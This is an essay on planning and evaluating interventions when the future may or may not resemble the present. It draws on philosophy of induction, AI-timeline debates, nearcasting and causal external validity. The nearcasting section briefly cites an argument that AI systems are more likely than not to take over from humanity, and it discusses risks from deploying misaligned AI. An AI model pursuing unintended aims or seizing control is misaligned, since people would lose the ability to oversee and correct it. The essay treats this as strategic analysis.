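# Why interventions are easier to plan and evaluate when the future resembles the present

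## What does it mean for a future world to resemble the present?

People who try to improve the future have to act before they know what it will be like. A legislature passes a law that takes effect in five years, and a foundation funds research that may produce results in fifteen. Both are interventions, which are actions people take deliberately to change an outcome. An intervention has to work in whatever world exists when its effects occur, so anyone who plans one also chooses, knowingly or not, which possible futures to plan for.

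A common argument for favouring futures that resemble the present is that they are easier to plan for. If today's governments, companies, machines and habits still exist, what planners know about them will still apply, so planners can better foresee what an action will do and later check whether it did. Critics reply that technology and society may change so deeply that today's methods stop working, and that a future that is easy to plan for may be neither likely nor important. Much of the dispute depends on what "resemble" means, which is more complicated than it seems.

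### The argument in premises

The argument runs like this:

1. To plan an intervention, or to judge afterwards whether it worked, people need to know how the action leads to its effects.
2. What people know about how actions lead to effects comes from the past and the present.
3. That knowledge applies better to a future world the more the conditions behind it persist there.
4. More of those conditions persist in a world that resembles today's.
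5. So, other things being equal, people can plan and evaluate interventions better when they aim them at worlds that resemble today's.

Someone can know how an action leads to its effects without knowing the full mechanism. A doctor can sensibly prescribe a drug whose chemistry nobody understands if patients in good trials recovered on it. The argument depends mainly on premises 3 and 4. In premise 4, "those conditions" are the particular features of the world that an intervention depends on. If they could be any features at all, the premise would be only a definition. A future can share nearly everything with today and still lack the one feature the plan needed.

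The conclusion is also narrower than it may sound. It concerns how well people can plan for a world, and leaves open how probable that world is and how much hangs on it. To put these together, planners often use expected value: they multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the products. William MacAskill and Mia Taylor take this approach in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They separate the probability of a scenario from its leverage, the expected good that a unit of effort does there if the scenario occurs. With *p* for probability and *L* for leverage, a unit of effort that could pay off in several scenarios has

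expected value = *p*₁*L*₁ + *p*₂*L*₂ + …

A less likely world can still be the better one to plan for, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a world much like today's has a probability of 0.2 and a very different world has a probability of 0.8. A project that suits only the familiar world does 10 units of good there, for an expected value of 2. A project that suits only the strange world does 2 units there, for an expected value of 1.6. The first project has the higher expected value, although its world is a quarter as likely. If its leverage were 6 instead of 10, its expected value would be 1.2, and the second project would be better. Ease of planning can increase leverage, but so can larger stakes or a shortage of other people working on the problem, and none of these changes how likely the world is.

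### Five respects of resemblance

A future world can resemble today's more or less closely in at least five respects. The first is its actors, meaning who holds office, which companies lead and which groups campaign. The second is its institutions, the laws, courts, markets and treaties that usually outlast the people who run them. The third is technology, and the fourth is values, meaning what people want and what they will put up with. The fifth is causal relations, such as whether a higher price still cuts sales or whether a public pledge still binds the company that made it.

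In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares 2028 with 2035, and the comparison touches all five. Ord expects that in 2028 the United States would probably have the same president, and that the major players and main technologies would be much the same as when he wrote, in early 2026. By 2035, two presidential elections will have passed. A burst bubble may have taken out the leading AI companies, unemployment may have reached double digits, and the public may hold much stronger views about AI and its regulation. Causal relations may also have changed. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to hold China back, but by 2035 the controls would have given China thirteen years and a strong incentive to build its own chip industry, and so may have helped it get ahead. If so, a planner who knew only their early effect would wrongly expect them to still be holding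 China back.

Interventions work through causal relations. Actors, institutions, technology and values matter to a planner largely because they keep those relations stable. A change is structural when it alters the relations themselves, and not only the circumstances in which someone acts.

For planning an intervention, a future world resembles the present if the intervention would still have the same effect, regardless of how similar the two worlds look. Suppose a dentist's receptionist phones every patient the day before an appointment because patients who get a call turn up more often. Five years later, the dentist, receptionist and telephone are the same, and patients care about their teeth as much as before. But spam has led people to ignore calls from numbers they don't recognise, so the reminders no longer improve attendance. Now suppose instead that the dentist has retired, a chain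 has bought the practice and moved it across town, and software sends the reminders as text messages, but a reminder the day before still brings people in.

Although the surgery itself hadn't changed, spam callers had made people less willing to answer unknown numbers. The surgery's reminders depended on people answering such calls, but nobody would have thought to list that as a condition.

Whether a future world resembles the present therefore depends on the intervention. A vaccination programme needs human immune systems and working clinics, so it may continue through several changes of government. A lobbying campaign that relies on one minister's sympathy will probably fail once that minister leaves office. Describing a future world as "80% similar" to today's is of very little use to a planner unless the description is tied to a specific intervention.

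### Nearness and likelihood

Distance in time is a tempting stand-in for resemblance, and often a fair one. Ord's essay for Forethought puts it as a general rule that the longer transformative AI takes to arrive, the more the world will differ when it does, partly in ways people can predict and partly through plain chance. The rule has exceptions in both directions. April 2020 was only three months away from January 2020, and a great many plans that made sense in January had stopped working. A world in 2045 where AI progress stalled long ago might share more with today than a world in 2032 where it did not. (Gradual change is a separate matter again, since a world can travel a long way from today's in small steps.)

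Much of the present debate depends on the term "transformative AI", which means AI whose effects on society match or exceed those of the Industrial Revolution. Muehlhauser stresses how large a change this is in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, a note for the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. When he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, the change after the Industrial Revolution was far larger than any other, including those during the Black Death and both world wars. Ord's essay for Forethought uses looser markers, such as AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable or has doubled the global rate of technological progress.

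Timelines are estimates of how long it will be until transformative AI arrives. They are best given as a probability distribution over dates. Ord's own distribution is very wide, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. He gives transformative AI only about a one in five chance of arriving within five years. On his numbers, then, the scenario that the argument says is easiest to plan for, where AI arrives in a world most like today's, is fairly improbable. Someone with shorter timelines would consider it more likely. Either way, its probability has to be estimated from evidence about AI, not from how easy it is to plan for.

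Resemblance also depends on which moment planners consider. *Timelines to what?*, an essay in Coefficient Giving's newsletter, proposes asking when the most important decisions about AI will be made, and treating those decisions as distributed over time rather than falling at a single deadline. If many of them come early, an intervention that shapes them can take effect in a world still close to today's, however strange the world becomes later.

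### Why expect the future to be like the past at all?

Premise 3 assumes that past experience can guide expectations about the future. David Hume asks what justifies this assumption in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748). He remarks that even Adam could not have told from the look of water that it would drown him. People learn such things only from experience, which is the idea behind premise 2. But experience informs us directly only about the cases we have met. Hume gives the example of inferring, from the fact that bread nourished him before, that other bread will nourish him at another time. "The consequence seems nowise necessary," he writes.

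In the encyclopedia entry *The Problem of Induction*, Henderson reconstructs Hume's reasoning as a dilemma. Inferring that bread will nourish us because it has before relies on the principle that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, known as the Uniformity Principle or, sometimes, the Resemblance Principle. Pure logic cannot prove this principle, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. Experience cannot prove it either, because any argument from experience already assumes it. Hume still thought that only "a fool or madman" would dispute the authority of experience, and that habit, not argument, leads us to expect the future to resemble the past.

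Hume's doubt about induction applies equally to whether bread will nourish us next week and to the politics of the year 3000, so it gives planners no reason to trust forecasts about familiar worlds more than forecasts about strange ones. Outward likeness doesn't settle which inferences to trust either. Hume observes that nothing is so alike as eggs, yet nobody expects them all to taste the same.

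In *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003), the philosopher of science John Norton argues that facts about a particular domain, rather than general rules of reasoning, justify inductive inferences. He compares two inferences with the same form. Some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, therefore all samples do; some samples of wax melt at 91°C, therefore all samples do. The bismuth inference is safe enough for chemistry textbooks to rely on, but the wax inference is poor. Norton explains the difference by the chemistry of the two materials. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element are generally uniform in their physical properties, whereas "wax" is a loose name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons. Norton's slogan is that all induction is local, because the facts that justify an inference hold only within their domain.

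This makes premise 3 more specific. The dentist's confidence in the phone calls was justified because people answered unknown numbers, and the general sameness of the surgery was irrelevant. A practical lesson of Norton's theory is to move the risk from the vague form of the inference ("it worked before") to a definite fact that someone can investigate.

Norton's account is less complete as a reply to Hume. Each fact that licenses an inference needs support from other facts, which need support in turn. Norton maintains that this regress is neither infinite nor demonstrably harmful, but concedes that how it ends is an open question. I doubt that planners need to wait for the answer. It matters more to them that Norton's best examples come from physics and chemistry. Bismuth will melt at the same temperature in 2100, but the facts that license a forecast about voters or companies hold only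 for a particular place and period, so planners also have to guess how long that period will last.

### From Moore to the present debate

In a passage from *Principia Ethica* (1903) that Tarsney quotes in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, G. E. Moore holds that we know far too little about causes and effects to tell how the effects of two different actions will differ, except over a fairly short period. He says that nobody who thinks about consequences would look beyond a few centuries at most, and that people generally consider a choice rational if they expect its good effects to outweigh its bad ones over the next few years, or even just the next few days. Moore is doubting our ability to foresee the difference between doing one thing and doing another. A planner needs to foresee that difference, which is harder than foreseeing roughly what the world will be like.

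Philosophers have taken the question up again because of longtermism, the view that we should care especially about how the far future goes. Greaves and MacAskill's *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) goes further and argues that the far-future impact of our actions is their most important feature. The far future could hold vastly more value than the near future, but people can predict much less of it. Tarsney asks whether the importance of the future grows faster than our ability to predictably influence it shrinks. His models give mixed results, and on some plausible assumptions the case for longtermism holds only by relying on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits. Webb's *Formalising the "washing out hypothesis"* (2021) models an altruist whose signals about an intervention's value get noisier the further ahead its effects lie. If predictability falls fast enough, the long-term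 effects wash out and the near-term effects determine the decision. In *Don't make moral calculations based on the far future*, published in The Latecomer, Eric Schwitzgebel allows that we can guess at the consequences of our actions over a hundred years, maybe a thousand, but he would give no weight to guesses about a billion years ahead.

These writers mostly measure distance in years. People who set AI strategy come closer to measuring it by resemblance, because they have to decide which arrival date to prepare for. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney lists "predictability" among four reasons to favour early dates, since we can act more effectively if advanced AI comes soon and we have a better picture of how it would be built. The same idea underlies nearcasting, the practice of answering strategic questions as if the key events took place in a world otherwise much like today's. Delaney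 also gives five reasons to favour later dates, including that some work, such as building a movement, takes many years to produce results. He tentatively favours planning around dates somewhat earlier than the median. Ord, in an essay for Forethought, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same facts. He argues that because later worlds will differ so much, people who take them seriously should be less keen on approaches that fit only the details of today.

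The problem is sharper for animal welfare advocates, because much of their work assumes that farms, food companies and consumers will stay roughly as they are. *How I'm thinking about the next 3 years*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks whether anyone in the 1820s could have predicted factory farming. It suggests building up the movement's general capacity as one strategy that might help in many different futures. *The future will be weirder than that*, another post on the forum, objects to colleagues who treat AI as a powerful but normal technology, like the steam engine. It argues that either AI progress slows down or superintelligent AI makes the world radically strange, and that there is no plausible future in which transformative AI arrives and factory farming persists. If that is right, how closely the future resembles the present depends largely on whether AI progress slows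 down, rather than declining smoothly over time. A campaign that takes fifteen years to help any animals is then, in effect, relying on that slowdown.

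## Why is it easier to plan for a world like today's?

Suppose a charity wants bakers to put less salt in bread. It needs to know who decides how much salt is allowed, what powers that person has, what bakers' equipment and recipes allow, and what would persuade the person to act. Today it may know that the health minister decides and can set a legal limit, that bakeries can meet the limit with the machines they own, and that the minister worries about what strokes cost hospitals. So the charity writes a short briefing on hospital costs, attaches a draft limit that bakers can meet, and asks for a meeting.

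Every part of that plan depends on one of the answers. If a trade agreement has handed food standards to an international body, the minister can't set a limit. If a new minister cares mainly about the price of food, the pages on strokes won't persuade them. In a world like today's, planners have most of these answers or can get them by asking around. In an unfamiliar world, they have to guess at each one, and the number of combinations of possible answers grows quickly.

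### Four unknowns

Suppose each of the four questions has three possible answers. The charity then faces 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 cases, and a fifth question with three answers would raise that to 243. Writing even 81 plans is impractical, so the charity will probably write one, for the case in which today's answers still hold.

How well that works depends on how likely each answer is to hold when the plan is used. Suppose each of the four holds with probability 0.9, and assume for now that they are independent, so a change in one doesn't affect the chance of a change in another. The plan then fits all four with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. In a world that has changed more, where each answer holds with probability 0.4, the plan fits with probability 0.4⁴, or about 0.026. Each answer is a little less than half as likely to hold, but the plan is about 26 times less likely to fit.

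Back-up plans also help much more in the familiar world. Each of the four questions has two other answers, so there are eight cases in which exactly one answer has changed. If the charity prepares for these eight and the original case, its nine plans cover about 95% of the probability in the familiar world and about 18% in the changed one.

The four answers are unlikely to be independent, since one election can both replace the minister and change what the government cares about. To allow for this, the charity should multiply the probability that the first answer holds by the probability that the second holds *given that the first does*, and so on. Suppose the first answer holds with probability 0.4 in the changed world, and each later answer holds with probability 0.8 if all the earlier ones do. The plan then fits with probability 0.4 × 0.8³, or about 0.20, which is eight times the earlier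 figure. If the four answers either all hold or all fail, the plan fits with probability 0.4 in the changed world and 0.9 in the familiar one.

So correlation between the answers can greatly shrink the familiar world's advantage, but with these numbers it can't remove it. In the familiar world, each of the four answers fails with probability 0.1, so the chance that at least one fails is at most 0.4, and the plan fits with probability at least 0.6. In the changed world, each answer holds with probability 0.4, so a plan that needs all four fits with probability at most 0.4.

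However, correlation makes the back-up plans less useful. If all four answers change together, worlds with exactly one changed answer never occur, and eight of the charity's nine plans are wasted. The charity needed a plan for the world where all four have changed, which is also the hardest one to write.

### Which details are easier to predict?

People who argue about AI timelines have listed the details that planners can predict better if transformative AI arrives sooner. They include which organisations will have the money, chips, data and engineers to build it, how many of them will have access to the most advanced systems, and who will hold the influential posts. The technical details include how developers will train and use the system, how much data, hardware and electricity the training will take, how far algorithms will have improved by then, and whether progress will have come smoothly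 or in jumps. Planners can also better predict what the system's weaker predecessors will already have done to society.

A planner in 2023 could be far surer who would be president of the United States in 2024 than in 2050. The confidence about 2024 came mostly from the president's term, which ran until January 2025. Confidence of this kind can drop sharply on a particular day, and the planner would have been much less sure who would be president after the term ended.

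The list largely leaves out motives, which can change even when the same people stay in their jobs. Multiplier, Coefficient Giving's newsletter, has a shorter list that comes closer to including them. It argues that if transformative AI comes soon, we probably know which countries and companies are most likely to develop it, the general techniques they will use, and the political leaders and dynamics that will govern its development. The essay also distinguishes work that needs these details from work that doesn't. A master's degree in public policy is fairly flexible and remains useful if AI takes longer than expected, but research aimed at a late arrival has to speculate about how people will be developing AI by then, and may get it wrong.

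If advanced AI arrives late, Delaney writes, progress might stall in a long "AI winter" and resume with something other than large language models. It is less clear what anyone should do now to prepare for that, and the balance of power between countries is also harder to predict. Experience in the field lends this some support. Many people who work on AI safety think that most early research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend, is very unlikely to be useful, largely because the researchers didn't know what advanced systems would be like. Nobody seems to have checked this impression with a count, but it is what one would expect of plans made long in advance, given the four-unknowns arithmetic.

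In a comment on Ord's *Broad Timelines* on the Effective Altruism Forum, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt says that people can target their approaches more easily at short timelines, "where less has changed". He also says that short timelines make it easier to work in "near mode", the concrete, practical way people think about things close at hand, as opposed to the abstract way they think about distant things. He expects this to have various benefits, mostly by reducing psychological biases.

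These claims need different evidence. Planners can check the claim that less will have changed by looking at how long ministers, companies and techniques tend to last. The claim about near mode is about the planners themselves, who might think more carefully about a world they can picture or might only feel more confident about it.

### Nearcasting

Nearcasting is an attempt to build a method on the advantage of planning for a familiar world. Holden Karnofsky's *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022) and the series it belongs to were a response to a problem he had met as a grant-maker. He believed that advanced AI could make this the most important century in human history, but he could name few actions that would clearly help. Many actions that would help under one theory of how things will go would do harm under another. If the main danger is that developers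 racing each other will become careless, getting them to cooperate and slow down makes sense. But if it matters most who builds the technology first, slowing a responsible developer could be a serious mistake.

To choose between these options, a funder has to judge how serious the threat is from misaligned AI, meaning AI with aims its developers never intended. That is very hard to judge when nobody knows when in the coming decades the technology may arrive or what methods will produce it. So Karnofsky assumed a world much like the present one. In one version, companies would soon build transformative AI with methods like those they already used.

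Karnofsky took the name "nearcasting" from election nowcasts. The American polling site FiveThirtyEight published a "Now-Cast" of who would win an election held that day, which is easier to work out than who will win the actual election. Karnofsky thought that imagining transformative AI *today* went a bit too far, so he settled for a world close to today's. The comparison explains the idea well, but it isn't a reason to trust the results more, because people who nearcast transformative AI have no equivalent of FiveThirtyEight's voter polls or of the election that soon followed.

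The series follows a fictional AI company called Magma. Karnofsky borrowed it from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, whose argument appears in Cold Takes' *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*. Cotra argues that AI systems are more likely than not to take over from humanity under three simplifying assumptions, one of which is that companies race ahead without pausing. Karnofsky's Magma has more room to be careful. His scenario runs as follows:

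- Magma's leaders have good reason to believe they can build transformative AI soon, say within a year.
- They would use "human feedback on diverse tasks". Roughly, people let a system attempt all sorts of tasks and signal approval or disapproval until it becomes very good at winning approval.
- Magma can deploy a system 6 to 24 months later than it otherwise would, and spend the time on safety, without a competitor deploying a similar but less safe system first. It may be well ahead, or its closest rivals may be about as cautious as it is.
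- Otherwise little has changed. Deep learning is still the main method, and researchers still can't say much about what goes on inside a model. AI has many new commercial uses, but it can't yet fully automate science, and the world economy isn't growing by more than 30% a year, which would be very roughly ten times its current rate.

This deals with three of the four unknowns: who decides, what they can do and what technology they use. When Karnofsky discusses how Magma should deploy its systems, he settles the fourth by assuming that the company really is trying to achieve a good outcome for humanity. He also adds an international agency that tracks AI projects and acts against dangerous ones. No such agency existed, and he grants that it is more speculative than Magma. A nearcast can therefore depart from the present where the author finds it useful.

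Fixing the setting narrows the funder's question. Magma might cause a catastrophe by deploying a misaligned system, but if it waits, someone less careful might cause one instead. Its leaders have to ask whether another six months of testing would reduce the risk from their own system by more than it would increase the risk from everyone else's. That question is still difficult, but people can at least list what the answer depends on.

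Karnofsky hopes nearcasting will have several benefits, though he calls them all speculative. A nearcast gives planners a starting point. Once they have worked out what would be best in Magma's world, they can ask how the real future is likely to differ and which of their conclusions that would change. It also directs attention to worlds where AI comes soon and people have little time to react, which makes thinking ahead especially valuable (whether such worlds should get priority is a separate question). People can also repeat the exercise every few years and compare the results. He suspects they would learn more from this than from continually refining a best guess about a world thirty years away.

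He calls this feedback loop better than most of what the field has, but he doesn't call it good. That seems about right. Planners could compare a nearcast from 2022 with a later one to see how their advice had shifted as the world changed, but the comparison wouldn't show whether either set of advice would have worked.

He has considerable reservations. The scenario implies a faster transition to transformative AI than he expects. People are also arguably bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures, and most of the best human knowledge has come from observation and experiment. He expects any nearcast to look "pretty silly in at least some respects" in hindsight. He still thinks people do too little of this work, partly because the case that they are bad at it is weaker than many assume. For instance, past futurists mostly didn't attach probabilities to their predictions, so their failures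 may be weak evidence of what people could achieve with better methods.

### Vivid pictures and real knowledge

Greenblatt's point about near mode can also count against the argument. Someone planning for next year can picture a meeting with the minister in detail, including the likely objections. That detail may make her feel that she knows how the meeting will go, even though she has pictured only one way it could go.

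*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) shows that people's intuitions often break the conjunction rule, which states that two things can't be more probable together than either is alone. This happens because a specific case can seem more typical, or be easier to imagine, than the general category it belongs to. In one experiment, professional forecasters and planners estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The second group gave the higher probability, even though its scenario included everything in the first group's and added an invasion. The invasion provided a reason for suspending relations, which made the whole story easier to believe.

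A nearcast has the same structure. "A company builds transformative AI within fifteen years" is a claim with little detail. Adding that the company is called Magma, that it trains the system on human feedback and that it has up to two years to spare makes the claim less probable, even though it feels more convincing.

This matters for the four-unknowns example because the charity has to estimate its own probabilities. Suppose it can picture today's arrangements so clearly that it gives each answer a 0.9 chance of holding, when the true chance is 0.7. It will put the chance that its plan fits at 0.9⁴, or 66%, when the real chance is 0.7⁴, or 24%. Fairly modest overconfidence about each answer nearly triples its estimate for the whole plan. Errors like this may well explain some of the apparent ease of planning for familiar worlds.

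Fixing the setting also brings less agreement than one might hope. Two researchers worked through the Magma scenario together in detail, and then each estimated the chance that Magma would avoid a catastrophe caused by AI. One said 25% and the other 56%. They differed more sharply over the effect of doubling the effort to reduce the risk. One thought it would change the risk by about 3% in relative terms, the other by about 0.4%. Stipulating the company, the technology and the deadline hadn't resolved their disagreement about how actions lead to effects, which is what planners most need to know.

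Karnofsky accepts much of the objection. In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, a later nearcast on Cold Takes, he writes that he made the story concrete enough to visualise, so its details are very unlikely to match the future. He defends a nearcast as only a first approximation, like asking where a ship is pointing now before asking where it will end up. The navigator doesn't expect the ship to hold its course, but she needs to know its heading before she can correct it.

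The reply is sound for worlds that differ from the nearcast in only a few respects. If each of today's four answers has a 0.9 probability of holding, a planner should expect to correct fewer than one of them. If each has a 0.4 probability, she should expect to correct two or three, which mostly means writing a new plan. She may also correct too little because she has spent months working on the old one.

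Planners need some detail to tell good actions from bad ones. "AI will matter a great deal this century" is much more probable than the Magma story, but it doesn't help a funder choose between slowing everyone down and backing a careful developer. Still, a plan doesn't need every detail of the story that inspired it. If someone reads about Magma and decides to develop better tests for dangerous behaviour in AI systems, it doesn't matter whether the real company has six months or two years to work with, but it may matter a great deal whether the system still learns from human feedback. She should worry about the probability of the few features her tests rely on, which she can find by asking, of each detail in the story, whether she would do anything differently if it were false.

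Some features of the future may be easier to predict far ahead than in the near term. Karnofsky points out that we can reasonably predict a rise in average global temperature over several decades, but not whether it will rain on a given day a few weeks from now. He is more comfortable predicting what a technology will be able to do at a given price than which products people will use, and he thinks the early commercial uses of AI are in some ways harder to predict than its long-run consequences. So a planner whose project depends on which AI products offices will be buying in three years may know less than she thinks, even if those offices look just as they do now.

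## Why is it easier to evaluate an action when the world stays similar?

Suppose a county council is considering a free bus to raise school attendance. Before it spends anything, the council wants to know whether the bus will raise attendance. Two years later, it wants to know whether the bus did. Nobody can observe the same county in the same years both with and without the bus, so the council has to estimate what attendance would have been without it.

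The cheapest way to evaluate the bus is to compare attendance before and after it was introduced. Say attendance was 80% before and 89.6% afterwards. If nothing else that affects attendance changed, the bus added 9.6 percentage points. But perhaps the second winter was mild, fewer children caught flu, and attendance would have risen to 82% without the bus. Attributing the whole increase to the bus is therefore reasonable only if very little else that affects attendance changed.

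A randomised trial needs much less stability to show whether an action worked where it was tried. If the council draws lots to decide which areas get the bus, the areas without one have the same mild winter. Attendance there rises to 82%, and the 7.6-point difference between the two groups is the effect of the bus. The method also works in turbulent years, as long as the turbulence affects both groups alike and the council can still find and count the children.

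However, many interventions can't be assigned by lot. When a country signs a treaty, evaluators have to use earlier years or other countries to estimate what would have happened otherwise, which assumes that old patterns would have continued. Even from a perfect trial, the council only learns what the bus did in those areas in those two years. To decide whether to run it for another ten, the council has to judge whether it will keep having the same effect.

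### When does a result carry over to a later time?

The 7.6 points is an average. Suppose the bus adds 10 points in villages, where 70% of the children live, and 2 points in cities. Then the average effect is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6. Ten years later, families have moved, and only 30% of the children live in villages. If the effects in villages and cities are unchanged, the average is now 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4. A council that relied on the old average would overestimate the effect by 73%. It could correct this by reweighting the two effects by the new population shares of children.

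Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give the general rule. With a prime to mark the later population, its simplest form is

P′(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P′(z), summed over all values of z.

In this formula, x is the treatment (bus or no bus), y is the outcome (whether a child attends) and z is the group (village or city). "do(x)" means that someone sets the treatment, as in an experiment, rather than observing who gets it. P(y | do(x), z) is the probability of the outcome in each group in the original study, and P′(z) is each group's share of the later population. The council calculates the sum once with the bus and once without, and subtracts.

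The rule holds under certain conditions:

- Within each group, the treatment has the same effect at the later time as it had in the study.
- The treatment doesn't change which group people belong to. If families move to villages because there is now a bus, the council needs a different formula.
- The study included every group that exists later. A trial in villages and cities can't tell the council about children who attend school from home by video.

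Pearl and Bareinboim also assume that researchers can observe the later population, so P′(z) comes from data. A council deciding today about a bus for 2036 has to forecast the shares, and its forecast may be wrong even if all three conditions hold.

Structural change breaks the first condition. Suppose the bus's effect depends on how far a child lives from school. It adds 11 points for children who live far away and 1 point for those who live near. In villages 90% of children live far away, and in cities 10% do, so the average effect is 10 points in villages and 2 in cities. Then the government builds village schools, and the share of village children who live far away falls to 40%. The village effect falls to 0.4 × 11 + 0.6 × 1 = 5. With 30% of children in villages and 70% in cities, the true average is 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.9, but reweighting the old village and city effects still gives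 4.4.

If the council had recorded how far children had to travel, it could have reweighted by distance and got exactly 2.9. The change would then have been only a shift in shares, but it was structural for a council that knew only who lived in a village. This considerably qualifies the idea that evaluation needs an unchanging world, because evaluators can cope with more change when they better understand *why* something works.

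Reweighting can also make a good estimate worse. Suppose nobody moves and no schools open, but the government redraws its boundaries and reclassifies many villages as towns, so the recorded village share falls from 70% to 30%. The bus still adds 7.6 points, but a council that reweights will predict 4.4. Pearl and Bareinboim make the same point with an example that uses language skills as a proxy for age. The records alone may not show which kind of change has occurred, so someone has to know what caused the difference.

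Researchers handle this by drawing diagrams with arrows from causes to effects and marking every variable whose mechanism might differ between the two populations. Leaving a variable unmarked means assuming that its mechanism is the same in both. If every variable is marked, researchers can learn nothing about the new population from the study and have to start again there. A marker on a variable unrelated to the bus doesn't stop the council from using the study's results.

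### Policies that change the relations they rely on

In the bus example the world changed around the programme, but a programme can also cause the change. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued, in what is now called the Lucas critique, that standard economic models did not account for this. Economists built these models from relations they had estimated from past data, such as how much households spend at a given income. Those relations come from people's decisions, which depend partly on what they expect the government to do. When the government adopts a new policy, people decide differently, so relations measured under the old policy may no longer hold.

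The usual example is the Phillips curve, a pattern in which unemployment tends to be low when inflation is high. This pattern may not hold if a government raises inflation to lower unemployment. One explanation for the pattern is that when prices rise unexpectedly, firms mistake the rise for stronger demand for their own products and hire more people. If a government deliberately raises inflation year after year, people come to expect it. Workers ask for higher wages to match, firms realise that all prices are rising together, and the extra hiring stops. Many Keynesian economists thought the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s had mostly other causes, so the historical evidence is perhaps less clear than the theory.

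For the council, the critique means that a trial in a few areas may be a poor guide to the effects of a permanent bus everywhere. Once people can count on the bus, some parents will take cheaper houses further out, and officials may close small village schools. Neither would happen during a two-year trial. The trial's result would therefore mislead the council even if conditions stayed the same until it acted.

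When the future resembles the present, the easiest interventions to evaluate are those that people won't reorganise their lives around. A slightly better briefing for a minister is probably one of these, but people would reorganise their lives around a new constitution. The people who most want to shape the long-term future tend to be interested in changes more like a new constitution.

### The same villages in different years

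Most studies estimate an effect in a single year. Rosenzweig and Udry (2019), in *External Validity in a Stochastic World*, investigated how much such estimates depend on the year. One of their samples was 1,352 farming households in 75 communities in northern Ghana, with three years of data. An earlier experiment had randomly given some households cash or access to insurance against poor rain, and these households invested more in their fields at planting time. They used this increase to estimate the return on planting investments separately for 11 areas in each year.

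In one area, described as typical, the estimated return was 54% in the first year, −192% in the second and 248% in the third. Some of this was noise, as sampling error accounted for about half of the variance across all the estimates. But even after adjusting for noise by pulling the estimates towards the overall average, the area's returns were 32%, −112% and 146%. Returns varied more from year to year within an area than average returns varied between areas.

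They also studied farmers in six Indian villages over seven years, using the effect of official monsoon forecasts on planting decisions. From long rainfall records they calculated how often a one-year study would come close to the return farmers could expect over many years. The chance of coming within 10 percentage points was a little over 1% in India and about 2% in Ghana, and the chance of coming within 50 points was 6% in both. These figures overstate the chances because they account for variation in rain but not in prices, pests or anything else.

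The problem extends beyond crops. In Indonesia, Rosenzweig and Udry found that the return to schooling varied with the oil price and the exchange rate. They also cite Zhang's analysis of a well-known deworming trial. The trial's estimates may be up to twice what they would have been in a year of typical rainfall, because children would then have carried far fewer worms. A World Bank blog post on Rosenzweig and Udry's work adds that someone comparing two countries can mistake a passing drought in one for a lasting difference between them.

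These villages kept much the same farmers, crops and tools throughout, but returns still varied with the rain. Rain that varies around a steady pattern is easier to deal with than rain whose pattern shifts. The station at Tamale, in northern Ghana, has 65 years of rainfall records. If future rain follows the same distribution, researchers who know how returns depend on rain can estimate the whole range of likely returns from a few years of farm data. Rosenzweig and Udry used two of the Ghanaian years to predict the third, and the predictions were reasonably close. Their predictions were poor when they estimated the effect of rain from differences between places in a single year, with correlations between predicted and actual returns in later years ranging from −0.20 to 0.44.

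Stability therefore helps by keeping old records relevant, even when no two years are alike. A lasting shift in the climate would undermine this.

*From Local to Global* (Dehejia, Pop-Eleches and Samii, 2018) provides related evidence from over 100 replications of a single natural experiment, using census data from around the world going back to 1960. Parents whose first two children are the same sex are more likely to have a third, and the children's sex is a matter of chance, so researchers can use it to study family size and parents' work. In predictions of the size of these effects in a new setting, accounting for large-scale features of the setting reduced errors more than accounting for individuals' traits did. This is a problem for reweighting, because everyone in a study of one country and year lives in the same economy under the same laws. Researchers can use such a study to compare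 old people with young or villagers with city-dwellers, but not to learn how the effect depends on the economy or the laws.

### How well do evaluations predict one another?

The economist Eva Vivalt collected 635 evaluations of 20 kinds of development programme, from school meals to microfinance, of which 474 were randomised trials. For each pairing of programme and outcome, she estimated how much the true effect varies between studies, after allowing for sampling error. Vivalt explains on her blog that this variation determines how well anyone can predict the effect of a similar programme in another setting.

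Impact evaluations don't predict the results of similar studies very well. In *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, Vivalt (2019) reports that the median chance of correctly predicting the sign of a similar study's result is 67%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The median ratio of the prediction error to the average effect is 2.15. If a type of programme adds 2 points on average, a prediction for the next place is typically off by more than 4 points.

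The chance of correctly predicting the direction of an effect reached 90% for only a few combinations of intervention and outcome: bed nets and malaria, cash payments conditional on certain behaviour and school enrolment, and text-message reminders and attendance. For most outcomes of microfinance and financial literacy training, it was only slightly above 50%. A plausible reason is that some interventions need more things to go right before they have an effect. A bed net has to keep mosquitoes off a sleeping person, while a small loan raises income only if the borrower has a good use for it, customers have money to spend and the repayments don't cancel out the gain. Any of these conditions can differ in the next town.

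Researchers can identify the causes of some of the variation. Vivalt (2020), the published version of the work, finds that programmes run by governments have smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even allowing for sample size. So a ministry that adopts a charity's successful project should expect a smaller effect, even if the recipients are the same. Accounting for such characteristics can appreciably reduce the unexplained variation, but the 2019 results suggest that this depends on the programme. The single most useful characteristic removed about two-thirds of the variation between studies for deworming and children's weight, but only about 6% for conditional cash payments and school attendance. The two-thirds figure may be too high, since it comes from nine studies and Vivalt chose the characteristic because it fitted best.

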